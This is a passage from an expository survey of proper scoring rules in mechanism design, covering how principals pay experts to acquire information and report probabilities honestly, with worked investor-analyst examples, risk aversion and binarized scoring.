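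Many experts couldn't cover the losses they might face if they bought the project. Köhler works out the best contract when pay can't fall below zero, and finds that the principal buys less precision at a higher price. In one of his examples, the principal loses the squared error of her estimate, each unit of precision costs the expert 1, and the prior has a precision of 0.2. If the expert could buy the project, he would add 0.8 units, the point at which one more unit saves exactly what it costs. When pay can't fall below zero, the principal buys about 0.51 units and pays about 1.01 for them, about twice what they cost the expert.

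The factor of two arises because the expert is free to work less. Under Köhler's contract, expected pay grows with the square root of precision, so at the point where the pay for an extra unit of precision just covers its cost, total pay is twice total cost. The principal can't recover the difference without sometimes charging the expert. Our analyst does even better under the plain quadratic rule with payments between 0 and 100. He expects 81.25 for work that costs him at most 6.25, and he would get 75 without doing any work.

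### When the investor doesn't know the cost

So far the investor has needed to know c to choose the scale. If she guesses too low, nobody does the research, and if she guesses too high, she overpays. She could offer several contracts and let each agent pick the one that suits his costs, which Osband calls self-screening, or she could make agents compete for the job. Osband found that self-screening tends to be much less valuable than competition.

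Papakonstantinou and colleagues build the competition into the scoring rule in two stages. First, every agent reports his costs, and the principal gives the job to the agent with the lowest reported cost for the required precision. Then the principal scores that agent's forecast with a strictly proper rule, using the second-lowest reported cost to set its scale and constant.

Suppose three analysts could run the test, at costs of 4, 5 and 8. The analyst with a cost of 4 wins the contract, which the investor designs as if his cost were 5. She sets the scale at 16 × 5 = 80 and subtracts 60 from every payment. His expected payment is then 0 if he does nothing and 5 if he runs the test, so he runs it and expects to keep 1 after his cost. The investor pays this extra 1 because she doesn't know his cost.

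No analyst gains by lying about his cost. The winner's contract doesn't depend on his own report, so misreporting his cost changes nothing unless it loses him the job and its profit of 1. If the analyst with a cost of 8 claimed a cost of 3, he would win a contract designed for a cost of 4. He could then expect to be paid 4 for work that costs him 8, or nothing if he didn't work.

But the winner must be willing to lose money. If he reports 0.75, he receives 15 after a success and owes 25 after a failure. The investor could add the 60 back so that no payment is negative, but then the winner would collect 60 for idling, and every analyst would claim a cost of zero to get the job. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that in their general mechanism, too, guaranteeing that payments are never negative removes the reason to report costs honestly. Their proof also requires that the agents' cost curves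 never cross. If one agent is cheaper at rough estimates and another at precise ones, honest cost reports are no longer guaranteed.

When effort can vary, the winner also does more work than the principal asked for, because she has scaled his reward for someone with higher costs. The amount of extra work depends on the scoring rule. In the model with constant costs per unit, suppose the winner's cost is 1, the runner-up's is 1.5 and the principal asks for one unit of precision. The winner supplies 1.5 units for an expected payment of about 2.1 under the logarithmic rule, and 2.25 units for about 3 under the quadratic rule. She has no use for the surplus, so the logarithmic rule is better for her, provided she can collect its unlimited fines. If she asked for less than she needs and relied on the winner to overshoot, his reported cost would affect his contract, and he would have a reason to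 misstate it.

### When research is unwelcome

All this assumes that the principal wants better-informed reports, but sometimes she wants to know what people already believe. Tsakas gives the example of marketers who ask a sample of consumers how likely a new product is to be better than the existing ones. The marketers want to predict how the whole population will behave, and the rest of the population isn't being paid to learn about the product. If the reward leads people in the sample to try the product before answering, their reports will be honest and perhaps more accurate, but will no longer represent what everyone else believes. Tsakas quotes the economists Andrew Schotter and Isabel Trevino, who call this "a type of Heisenberg problem".

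The remedy is a rule with enough curvature to make honest reporting the agent's best choice, but too little to make research worthwhile. Tsakas calls a proper rule *robust* if, at every prior, an agent does strictly better by learning nothing before he reports. Whether a rule is robust depends on what learning costs. In a common model, the cost is a constant κ times the expected fall in *entropy*, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. The quadratic rule is then robust if its scale is at most 2κ. If κ is 50, the 75% test costs the analyst about 6.54 but would gain him only 6.25 at a scale of 100, so he doesn't run it. If κ is 40, the test costs him about 5.23, so he would run it at that scale. The investor would have to cut the scale to 80 to be sure that no research was worthwhile.

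Tsakas proves that a robust rule exists for a family of cost functions that includes this one, although the rule may not be quadratic. For instance, when learning takes very little effort near certainty, some agents with priors close to 0 will do a little research however small the quadratic rewards are. But shrinking the scale keeps their posteriors close to their priors, so the principal still gets nearly the belief she wanted. A smaller scale also helps when she is unsure of the costs. If she knows only that κ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a quadratic rule with a scale of 0.2 has a 90% chance of being robust.

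Shrinking the scale also shrinks the reward for honesty. At a scale of 0.2, misreporting a belief by 0.1 lowers an agent's average reward by only 0.002, so a consumer who wants to please the interviewer loses almost nothing by giving a number they don't believe.

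## Which accuracy reward gives the strongest reason to work?

Every strictly proper rule makes the honest report the best one, but some give the agent far more reason to work than others. Under the quadratic rule with payments between 0 and 100, the analyst would not do research that cost him 10, because his acquisition incentive was only 6.25. Li and colleagues look for the proper rule that maximises this incentive when payments must stay within fixed limits. In their model, effort is all or nothing, and the principal knows the agent's prior.

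### A V with its tip at the prior

In the analyst's case the best rule is the zero-one rule, which pays him 100 for naming the right outcome and nothing otherwise. He expects 50 if he does no research and 75 if he does, because the research makes him right three times in four. His acquisition incentive is therefore 25, and he does the work. The investor also pays a diligent analyst less on average, 75 instead of the 81.25 she would pay under the quadratic rule.

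The curve of this rule is a V, with a height of 50 at the prior of 0.5 and 100 at both 0 and 1. No other shape does better, because the curve of any proper rule is convex and so never rises above the straight lines joining its height at the prior to its heights at 0 and 1. Replacing the curve with these lines leaves the agent's expected payment at the prior unchanged and never lowers it at the posteriors. The new rule also stays within the payment limits, because neither line is steeper than the old curve was at 0 and 1.

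The small bets from the earlier section show where the quadratic rule loses its force. It spreads its weight evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1. Research that moves the belief to 0.25 or 0.75 never carries it past a threshold outside that range, so half the weight does nothing. A bet inside the range is worth less the further its threshold lies from the prior, and on average it is worth half as much as a bet at the prior itself. That leaves the quadratic rule with a quarter of the V's incentive. The gap is wider when the evidence is weaker:

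| How often the test is right | Incentive under the quadratic rule | Incentive under the V |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 10 |
| 75% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 90% | 16 | 40 |
| Always | 25 | 50 |

When the prior isn't 0.5, the investor has to move the tip to match it. At a prior of 0.9, the zero-one rule gives the analyst no reason to run the 75% test. The investor should instead let him choose between a bet that pays 100 if the project fails and one that pays 11.1 if it succeeds. Both bets are worth 10 at the prior, so he needs information to prefer one of them. With the test he expects 15, so his incentive to run it is 5, compared with 0.96 under the quadratic rule.

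With three or more outcomes, Li and colleagues give the agent a budget for placing bets. As Liu and Saona describe the mechanism, the agent can buy a payment on each outcome, up to the ceiling, at a price per unit equal to the outcome's prior probability. Suppose the priors are 0.5 for success, 0.3 for breaking even and 0.2 for failure, and the analyst has 50 to spend. His research changes these to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A payment on failure is now worth twice its price, so he buys the full 100 for 20. He spends the other 30 on a payment of 60 on success, which is the next best value. He now expects to receive 64, whereas before the research he expected 50 however he spent the budget. The principal still has to work out which budget gives the largest gain.

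### What the V gives up

Under the V, reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 all earn the analyst the same, so an honest report is only one of his best options. This does no harm when the research has just two possible results, since the investor can infer 0.75 from "success". But suppose the research could lead him to a probability of success of either 0.6 or 0.9, and she has to pay 80 for the chance of getting 100 back. She should invest only at 0.9, and the V gives him no reason to tell her which probability he reached.

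Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule makes honesty the only best reply again. If the investor adds 5% of the quadratic payment to 95% of the V payment, the acquisition incentive falls only from 25 to about 24.1. But the incentive to report the exact probability is also small. An analyst who believes 0.75 and reports 0.9 loses about 0.11 on average. Under a half-and-half mixture he would lose about 1.1, but his acquisition incentive would be 15.6. So an investor who needs the exact probability, and doubts that a loss of 0.11 is enough to make the analyst report it, has to give up some of the incentive to work.

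She also must know the prior. If she puts the tip at 0.55 by mistake, the incentive drops from 25 to about 18.2. Li and colleagues prove that an error of e in the prior reduces the incentive by at most 3e times the ceiling, and they suggest estimating the prior from past outcomes. She doesn't need to know how good the research is, because the best V depends only on the prior.

What if she has no idea of the prior? Li and colleagues compare the quadratic rule with the best V for the case at hand, measuring both incentives as fractions of the ceiling. If the V achieves c, the quadratic rule achieves at least c². Our analyst is exactly at this worst case, since 0.25² is 0.0625. No rule chosen in ignorance of the prior can guarantee more than 32c², so the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available. (32 is a generous constant, and I wouldn't read much into its size.)

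### Several questions at once

Investors usually want to know several things about a project, so suppose ours asks about ten features, such as whether the permits will come through. The analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. One round of research covers all ten and has an independent one-in-ten chance of settling each one. His probability stays at 0.5 for any feature the research doesn't settle. His total pay can't exceed 100.

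The natural approach is to score every feature and average the scores, so each feature is worth at most 10 points. Settling a feature raises his expected reward on it from 5 points to 10. The chance of settling each one is 1/10, so each feature adds 0.5 points to his incentive and all ten add 5. With n features and a 1/n chance of settling each, the incentive is 50/n.

The investor could instead let the analyst choose, after the research, which single feature to score, and pay him 100 if he gets it right. There is a 65% chance that the analyst has settled at least one feature, which raises his expected payment from 50 to 100. His incentive to work is therefore about 32.6. With a hundred features it would still be about 31.7, while averaging would give 0.5.

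The agent himself has to choose which feature determines his pay. If the investor picks one at random, she avoids checking the rest, but her average payment is the same as under the averaging rule. Li and colleagues make this point about teachers who spot-check one of a student's reviews.

Letting the agent choose is provably optimal when the possible posteriors lie symmetrically around the prior, and in general it gives at least an eighth of the best possible incentive. Averaging can fall short by a factor proportional to n. In peer grading, the rule rewards students most for spotting rare mistakes. If 90% of proofs include the base case, a student who is sure that a particular proof lacks it expects about 50 points more than an idle student, while one who is sure that the proof includes it expects about 6 more.

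All this assumes that a single effort informs the agent about every feature. If each feature needed its own research, the analyst could research one and stop. For this case, Li and colleagues report in follow-up work that a nearly optimal rule pays the agent only if he predicts several features correctly. Even when one effort is enough, the investor has a reason to trust the analyst only on the feature he picked.

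### When the agent decides how much to learn

Treating effort as all-or-nothing suits a single test, but an analyst can often learn a little more by working a little more. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, model this with a coin whose chance of heads, p, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The expert must state the probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow. Today he can flip it as often as he likes, and each flip costs him c. Each flip is like looking up the result of one comparable project.

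After n flips and k heads, his belief is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One more flip will move it by an amount whose variance is about p(1 − p)/n². Let R(p) be the expected score of an honest report, the curve we called G earlier, and let R″(p) be its curvature. The flip then raises his expected score by about half the curvature times this variance, which is p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2n²). He stops when the gain falls to c, after about

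n ≈ √(p(1 − p)R″(p)/2c)

flips. The 100-point quadratic rule has a curvature of 200 everywhere. With a fair coin and a cost of 0.01 per flip, he stops after about 50 flips, and his estimate is typically off by about 0.07.

Halving that error takes four times as many flips, because errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. In this model, the number of flips grows only with the square root of the pay, whichever smooth rule the investor uses. She therefore has to multiply the payments by sixteen to get 200 flips from him.

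The choice of rule still affects what she gets for her money. Substituting the stopping rule into the usual formula for sampling error gives a typical error of [2c p(1 − p)/R″(p)]^(1/4) for a coin with bias p. Neyman and colleagues average the part that depends on the rule over all coins and call the result the *incentivization index*:

Ind = ∫₀¹ [x(1 − x)/R″(x)]^(1/4) dx

The expected absolute error is about 0.95 × c^(1/4) × Ind, so a lower index is better. The proof covers the limit as the cost of a flip approaches zero, and simulations agree with the result at larger costs. Such an index might not have existed, because one rule could have beaten another at a cost of 0.1, lost at 0.01 and won again at 0.001.

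For a fair comparison, each rule is scaled so that an expert who knows the coin exactly earns 1 on average and an expert who never flips earns 0. The index is then about 0.279 for the quadratic rule, 0.260 for the logarithmic rule and 0.253 for the best possible rule. Because of the fourth root, these small gaps in the index mean larger gaps in payment. To match the accuracy of the best rule, an investor would have to pay about 50% more under the quadratic rule and about 13% more under the logarithmic rule.

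The best rule bends most sharply near certainty, as the logarithmic rule does. Bending the curve there adds little to the total pay, because a bend at 0.95 raises pay only for experts whose coins lie beyond 0.95, and there are few of those. An investor who mainly fears large errors should instead use a rule that bends most in the middle. Neyman and colleagues show that as she cares more about the largest errors, the best curvature approaches a multiple of p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5. Coins near 0.5 are the hardest to estimate, and this rule gets experts to flip them enough extra times to make the typical error the same for every coin.

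### When the principal knows less

In Chen and Yu's *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (2021), the principal knows only a set of possibilities for what the agent's research might reveal. She picks the rule whose acquisition incentive is largest in the worst case. Chen and Yu limit the honest agent's *expected* payment at each belief, but individual payments can fall outside the limits. If the set contains one possibility, the best rule for two outcomes is again a V. With limits of 0 and 100, the investor could pay our analyst 100 for a correct call and fine him 100 for a wrong one. He would expect 0 if idle and 50 if diligent, twice the incentive he had when she couldn't fine him. If the set is finite, the best curve consists of straight pieces, and Chen and Yu give an efficient method for computing it.

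They also study agents who keep gathering data indefinitely, so each new piece of evidence moves their belief only slightly. If the principal knows little more than that these movements are shrinking, the quadratic rule is best among smooth rules. The worst case is a belief where the rule's curve R is flattest, and the quadratic rule has the same curvature everywhere. If she knows that the agent is flipping a coin, the logarithmic rule is best. After n flips of a coin with bias p, the next flip is worth p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2n²). The logarithmic rule's curvature is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so the flip is worth the same whatever the coin's bias.

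A principal who deals with the same agent many times can find a good rule by trial and error. In the model from *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Siyu Chen and colleagues, 2023), the principal announces a rule in each round, the agent researches and reports, and both then see the outcome. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) uses this model to find the rule that maximises the principal's profit, meaning the value of her decisions minus what she pays the agent. She can see which research method he uses (she might require him to host his survey on her website), but not what it costs him. She gradually learns how the costs compare by watching which method he picks under each rule.

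To get within ε of the best profit, their algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε³ in the earlier guarantee. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many rounds instead of eight. The agent in this model does whatever pays best in the current round, but a real analyst might realise that his choices affect the reward rule in later rounds, and act as though good research takes more effort than it does.

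### Research that takes time

Suppose the analyst is reading a company's accounts, looking for a red flag, and can stop whenever he likes. Each week without one makes him a little more confident that the project will succeed. After a month his belief has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, and a red flag would now lower it only to 0.6. Under the V with its tip at 0.5, he would predict success either way, so he stops looking.

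Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, study this problem for an agent who receives a reward of fixed value, such as an endorsement, with a probability that depends on his reports and the outcome. The principal wants him to keep working for as long as possible. The rule that gives the strongest incentive at his prior belief may not be the best, because the rule must also motivate him at the beliefs he will hold later. The best rule may even have to give him some chance of the reward when his prediction was wrong.

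Changing the rewards from week to week may not help. Raising them over time backfires, because the agent could idle for a month and then claim to have searched and found nothing. Lowering the reward for the outcome that now looks likelier could strengthen his later incentives, but it also makes the whole search less attractive at the start. Li and Libgober prove that a fixed rule with one final report does as well as any scheme in three cases: when the belief doesn't drift, when any flag settles the question, and when flags can only push the belief in one direction. Changing the rewards over time can help when flags are inconclusive and some of them point the same way as the drift, but only if the search is long enough, and two periods are never enough.

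### A prize for coming close

Sometimes the investor wants an estimate of a quantity, such as next year's earnings, and the agent can choose how precise to make it. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2024) studies a principal who has a fixed budget and no use for leftover money, so she wants the most precise estimate the budget can buy. For many kinds of error, her best option is to pay the whole budget if the report is within a set distance of the truth and nothing otherwise.

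The right distance depends on the precision she wants. With a very wide window, a careless analyst wins almost as often as a careful one, and with a very narrow window hardly anyone wins. If errors are normally distributed, a small improvement in precision raises the chance of winning most when the window extends one standard deviation on each side. For example, if the window extends 50 on each side, an analyst whose errors have a standard deviation of 50 wins 68% of the time, and if he cuts that to 40 he wins 79% of the time. He also does best by reporting his actual estimate, because a window centred anywhere else would give him a lower chance of winning.

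Wu gives the exact condition on the errors under which such a prize is best, no matter how much effort precision takes. Normal, logistic and uniform errors all meet it. The condition is different if the principal can keep what she doesn't spend. Both conditions hold exactly when a smaller error is always stronger evidence of higher precision, which economists call the monotone likelihood ratio property.

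### Why the recommendations differ

| Work | What the agent decides | Limit on pay | What the principal wants | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whether to do the research | Every payment | Largest incentive, known prior | V with its tip at the prior |
| Neyman and colleagues | How many flips to buy | Average payment | Smallest average error | Bends most near certainty |
| Chen and Yu | Whether to get the next signal | Expected payment at each belief | Largest worst-case incentive | V, quadratic or logarithmic, depending on what she knows |
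| Li and Libgober | How long to search | A reward of fixed value | Longest search | Fixed rule, or one that depends on timing |
| Wang and colleagues | Which method to use | Every payment | Highest profit | Found by trial and error |
| Wu | How precise to be | Every payment | Highest precision | Prize for landing close |

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers consider different kinds of effort. The V-shaped reward bends at only one threshold, which is ideal when the agent makes a single decision at a known prior. It works badly in the setting of Neyman and colleagues, where an expert can keep flipping a coin to learn its bias. An expert who has seen one head believes the chance of heads is 2/3, and the next flip will move that to 3/4 or 1/2. He can call heads in either case, so that flip alone doesn't raise his expected reward. An agent who can always learn a little more needs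 a reward curve that bends wherever his belief might end up.

The limit on pay matters about as much. Neyman and colleagues' best rule curves sharply near certainty because they limit only the average payment. If we keep the same index but cap every payment, as Li and colleagues do, the best curvature becomes proportional to the fifth root of p(1 − p), which is almost flat. The quadratic rule's error is then within half a percent of the minimum. So an investor who caps every payment and wants a precise probability can use the quadratic rule, even though it gave our analyst only a quarter of the available incentive to run a single test.

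The investor may also care more about how much she pays than about the size of the incentive. Papireddygari and Waggoner, in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022), look for the cheapest payments that get the research done when no payment can be negative. If our analyst's research costs 10, the cheapest scheme pays 40 for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. He expects 20 if he guesses and 30 if he works, and the extra 10 just covers his cost. The investor pays 30 on average, whereas under the quadratic rule she would need a scale of 160 and would pay 130 on average.

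Of that 30, the analyst keeps 20 after covering his costs, because he could have earned 20 by guessing. As with the quadratic rule, the investor can recover this by subtracting a constant, here 20, from every payment, but only if she can fine him for a wrong call. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) proves a much more general version for a risk-neutral agent who can choose what to learn. With large enough penalties, the principal does as well as if she could watch him work and pay him only for his effort.

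## What if the agent dislikes risk?

Until now the analyst has valued a gamble at its expected payment. Most people would give up some expected payment to avoid risk, and if the analyst would too, the proof that honest reporting is their best choice no longer applies.

Let u(z) be the utility the analyst gets from a payment of z. If he is risk averse, u rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit of money matters more to him when he has been paid little. He now chooses the report r that maximises

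q u(S(r, 1)) + (1 − q) u(S(r, 0)).

A proper scoring rule makes the honest report maximise the agent's expected payment. Unless the agent's utility function u is linear, a different report may maximise its expected utility.

Under the quadratic rule, honesty at a belief of 0.75 is a gamble between 93.75 and 43.75, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 for certain. The gamble is better by 6.25 on average, but Liu and Saona point out that a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75. Suppose his utility is exponential, u(z) = −e^(−θz), where θ measures how much he dislikes risk. With money counted in hundreds, he prefers the safe report to the honest one once θ exceeds about 2.3. (At that level he would swap a coin toss for 100 or nothing for a certain 26.)

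Even then, his best report is above 0.5. Reporting 0.5 carries no risk, and raising the report slightly amounts to a small bet at even money on something he thinks 75% likely, so he takes it. Each further increase widens the gap between his two possible payments and offers worse odds. At θ = 2.3 he stops at about 0.63. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove that under smooth proper rules that treat the two outcomes alike, a risk-averse agent's report lies strictly between 0.5 and his belief, unless the belief is 0, 0.5 or 1. They also prove that the report moves closer to 0.5 as he becomes more risk averse.

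### How far the report moves

Under a smooth proper rule, the analyst's best report satisfies

reported odds = believed odds × u′(payment after success) / u′(payment after failure),

where u′ is the utility of one more unit of money. If he thinks success likelier, he is paid more after a success, so the last factor is below 1 and pulls his report towards even odds. An analyst with square-root utility, u(z) = √z, who believes 0.75 reports about 0.69 under the quadratic rule.

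The formula has a simple solution when utility is exponential and the rule is logarithmic. If the investor pays a constant plus b times the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, the agent reports his believed odds raised to the power 1/(1 + θb). When θb is 1, he reports the square root of his odds. A belief of 0.75, or 3 to 1, becomes a report of 0.63, and a belief of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Our investor, who pays 90 for the chance of getting 100 back, should invest when the probability is 0.95, but she would decline if she believed the report of 0.81.

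Halving b improves this analyst's report from 0.63 to 0.68, but it also halves the stakes that motivate his research. Changing the scale doesn't affect the report of an analyst with square-root utility, because he cares about proportional changes in his pay. But if the investor adds a fixed bonus of 100 to every payment under the quadratic rule, his report rises from 0.69 to 0.72, because the same gamble worries him less when he is better off. The bonus doesn't change the report of the analyst with exponential utility.

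Keeping the payments small may not eliminate risk aversion. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people were noticeably risk averse even over small gambles.

With three or more outcomes the distortion can reverse the investor's ranking of two projects. Suppose the analyst reports under the logarithmic rule with θb equal to 1, and a project returns 0 if it fails, 90 if it does moderately well and 100 if it succeeds:

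| | Fails | Moderate | Succeeds | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, belief | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 49.9 |
| Project A, report | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 52.4 |
| Project B, belief | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 47.5 |
| Project B, report | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 55.6 |

The analyst thinks that both projects are equally likely to fail and that A is more likely to do very well, so A is better whatever the investor's attitude to risk. An investor who takes the reports at face value prefers B. The analyst's reports compress the differences between his probabilities, which favours B because it has two moderately likely good outcomes instead of one. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that such reversals are possible whenever there are more than two outcomes. They can't happen with two outcomes, because a higher belief always produces a higher report.

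### Paying through the inverse of the utility function

If the investor knows u, she can make the analyst's utility, instead of his pay, follow a proper score. She takes a proper score h and pays u⁻¹(h), the amount of money whose utility is h. His expected utility is then the expected value of h, which he maximises by reporting honestly. Liu and Saona credit this observation to Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010). Carvalho's *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (2015) traces the idea of adjusting a rule to the agent's utility back to Robert Winkler in 1969.

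For square-root utility, the inverse is the square. Start with the quadratic score on a scale of 0 to 10, which is 10[1 − (r − x)²], and square it:

payment = 100[1 − (r − x)²]².

At a belief of 0.75, an honest report now pays 87.9 after a success and 19.1 after a failure, while a report of 0.5 pays 56.25 for certain. Honesty is riskier than before, but its expected utility is 8.125, the same as that of a certain payment of 66, so he prefers it to the safe report. Misreporting lowers his expected utility by 10(r − q)². The proof is the same as in the risk-neutral case, with utility in place of money.

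The investor has to use the analyst's true utility function, u. If she offers this payment to a risk-neutral analyst, he reports 1 when his belief is 0.75, because squaring makes the large payments too attractive.

The cost of research causes a subtler problem. If the analyst spends money on research, he keeps the payment minus that cost, but the investor designed the rule for the square root of the payment alone. Exponential utility avoids this problem, because changing every outcome by the same amount doesn't affect how an agent with that utility ranks gambles. Economists call this property *constant absolute risk aversion*, and Liu and Saona adopt it partly for this reason. A cost of c then lowers the agent's *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment he would accept in place of a gamble, by exactly c.

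For this kind of agent, Liu and Saona characterise every proper rule. They replace each payment s by e^(−θs), which shrinks as the payment grows, so the agent wants its average to be as low as possible. The convex curve and its supporting lines from below become a concave curve G, positive everywhere, with supporting lines from above. If g(r) is the slope of the line that touches G at r, the payments are

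s(r, x) = −(1/θ) log[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)].

A rule is proper for an agent with risk aversion θ exactly when its payments have this form. If a bounded family of these rules converges as θ approaches zero, its limit is an ordinary proper rule for a risk-neutral agent.

The converted quadratic rule pays −(1/θ) log[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))h], in hundreds, where h = 1 − (r − x)² is the score on a scale of 0 to 1. At θ = log 2, about 0.69, an analyst who believes 0.75 and says so gets 91.3 if the event happens and 35.6 if it doesn't. He values this gamble at 75.2, which is more than the 67.8 he would get for certain by reporting 0.5.

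Liu and Saona assume that both parties know θ. In practice an investor would have to estimate it, and if she asked the analyst, he could misstate it if he expected her to use his answer. In *Proper scoring rules with general preferences*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019) propose a two-step procedure in which an agent with constant absolute risk aversion honestly reports both his risk aversion and his belief. In a separate note, *Dual Scoring*, they construct a rule for a principal who knows only an upper limit on the agent's risk aversion. The agent may still misreport under this rule, but only by a bounded amount.

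### Correcting the report afterwards

The investor can also leave the payments alone and correct the distortion in the report afterwards, without working out the analyst's utility function. In Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues' *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), the experimenter first uses the quadratic rule to ask each person about events whose probabilities are known, such as the roll of a die. The answers give a table for converting reports into probabilities. If our analyst reports 0.69 for an event that he knows has a probability of 0.75, the investor reads his later report of 0.69 on a project as a belief of 0.75.

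The questions of interest can then be about anything, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861 (an example from the experimental instructions in the paper's *Appendix D*).

This works only if different beliefs lead to different reports. They do for an agent with smooth utility, but real people report 0.5 too often. Across the known probabilities in the experiment, the 93 subjects reported 0.5 in 15.3% of cases, though it was the correct report in only 5% of them. One explanation is that people feel a payment below what they expected as a loss, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Someone who feels this way may report 0.5 for a range of beliefs to be safe, and no table can then recover which belief he held.

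Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker suggested adding a fixed amount to one of the two payments. If the investor adds 100 to her payment after a success, the analyst earns more after a success than after a failure for any report above 0. A report of 0.5 then pays 175 after a success and 75 after a failure, so it is no longer safe, and reports should stop crowding there. A risk-neutral agent would still report honestly, because the extra 100 is the same for every report.

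Hossain and Okui raise practical objections to correcting reports. Asking the calibration questions takes time, and people may treat risk differently in the calibration than in the task that matters. An investor who wanted one forecast from an analyst would first have to ask him a series of dice questions. The correction is more attractive when the same person will make many forecasts.

### Why one payment table cannot suit everyone

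A single table of payments that kept every risk-averse agent honest would be simpler, because the investor wouldn't need to know θ or measure anything. But Liu and Saona prove that, apart from paying a flat fee, the investor can in essence use such a table only to ask the agent which outcome is likelier.

An extremely risk-averse analyst who judges a report by the lower of its two payments will be honest at every belief only if that lower payment is the same for every report between 0 and 1. Otherwise he would choose a report with a higher minimum, whatever he believed.

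If two reports both pay this minimum after a failure, they must also pay the same after a success, because otherwise every analyst would prefer the one that paid more, whatever he believed. Likewise, reports that pay the minimum after a success must pay the same after a failure. That leaves at most two different pairs of payments, one for optimists and one for pessimists. Analysts with less extreme attitudes to risk have to switch between the pairs at the same belief as everyone else, which is possible only if the higher payment is the same in both pairs and the switch comes at 0.5.

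So the investor can use only the zero-one rule, under which the payment depends only on whether the analyst names the right outcome, though she can choose the two amounts. (She has a little more freedom for reports of exactly 0 or 1.) The analyst's attitude to risk doesn't affect his choice, because both options offer the same two payments and he picks the one with the better chance of the larger payment.

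According to Liu and Saona, Nicolas Lambert had already reached a similar conclusion in 2011 for a much broader class of agents. He also found that the principal can still elicit exact probabilities from these agents by paying fixed prizes and letting chance decide who gets them.

### Paying in chances of a prize

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. With a prize of 100 and the squared error as the penalty, it runs as follows:

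1. The investor announces the prize and the procedure.
2. The analyst reports a probability r.
3. The project succeeds or fails, and the investor computes the squared error, (r − x)².
4. A random device draws a number K, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that has nothing to do with the report or the project.
5. The investor pays the prize if the squared error is smaller than K, and nothing otherwise.

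Because K is uniform, the analyst's chance of winning is 1 − (r − x)², so a squared error of 0.0625 gives him a 93.75% chance. This is the earlier quadratic score, with probability of winning in place of money. If his belief is 0.75, he can expect to win 81.25% of the time by reporting it honestly, but only 75% of the time by reporting 0.5.

If P is his overall chance of winning, his expected utility is

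u(0) + P[u(100) − u(0)].

This is linear in P, whatever the shape of u, because he can end up with only two amounts of money. As long as he prefers 100 to nothing, the bracket is positive and he wants P to be as large as possible. P equals 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)², which is largest when he reports r = q. The safe report no longer protects him from risk, since it gives him only a 75% chance of the prize, which is lower than his chance if he reports q.

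In an earlier version of this idea, from 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf paid experimental subjects in lottery tickets to make them act as if they were risk neutral. Franklin Allen proposed a version for eliciting probabilities in 1987. Edi Karni's 2009 version draws a random number k between 0 and 1. If the analyst reports a probability of at least k, he gets the prize when the project succeeds. Otherwise, he gets the prize with probability k. Reporting his true belief guarantees him whichever gamble he thinks is better.

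Hossain and Okui show that their method works with other penalties, so the investor can also elicit a mean or a median. But the range of K has to cover the largest possible penalty, which can make the incentive weak. In the earlier example, the project might earn 0, 100 or 500, and the analyst's mean was 135. Squared errors can reach 250,000, so K has to range up to that number. If the analyst reports his median of 100 instead of his mean, he lowers his chance of winning by only about half a percentage point.

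Paying in chances also exposes the analyst to more risk than he needs to bear. For each report and outcome, the converted quadratic payment from earlier is exactly the certainty equivalent of the binarized gamble. (Liu and Saona interpret their own optimal rule this way, and the same holds for the quadratic score.) At θ = log 2, for instance, the analyst values a 93.75% chance of 100 at 91.3. He is therefore equally happy with either scheme. But an honest report at a belief of 0.75 costs the investor 81.25 on average under the binarized rule and 77.3 under the converted one. She needs to know his attitude to risk to use the converted rule, so not knowing it costs her about 4 on average.

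The analyst also has to weight his two chances of winning by his belief. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) describes a person who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and considers reporting 0.7. The lower report reduces his chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the event happens, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it doesn't. Weighted by his belief, the change lowers his overall chance of winning by one percentage point. Someone who compares the two changes without weighting them will find the lower report attractive, and many participants in the laboratory did shift their reports towards the middle.

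### Weighted probabilities and missing ones

Some people dislike risk in ways that a curved utility function can't capture. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people weight probabilities, typically giving small ones too much weight and large ones too little. Suppose the analyst believes 0.75 but acts as if the chance were 0.65. If the payment is adjusted only for his utility, he will report 0.65. Such rules therefore elicit *decision weights*, which is the point of Carvalho's title. The calibration approach does better because the analyst's answers about known probabilities reflect both the weighting and the curvature.

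Under the binarized rule, probability weighting does no harm as long as the agent always prefers a higher chance of winning. Hossain and Okui prove that this holds in prospect theory if only winning feels like a gain. They therefore advise against a consolation prize. If losing also brought a welcome payment, an agent who gave too much weight to a small chance of losing might value that chance.

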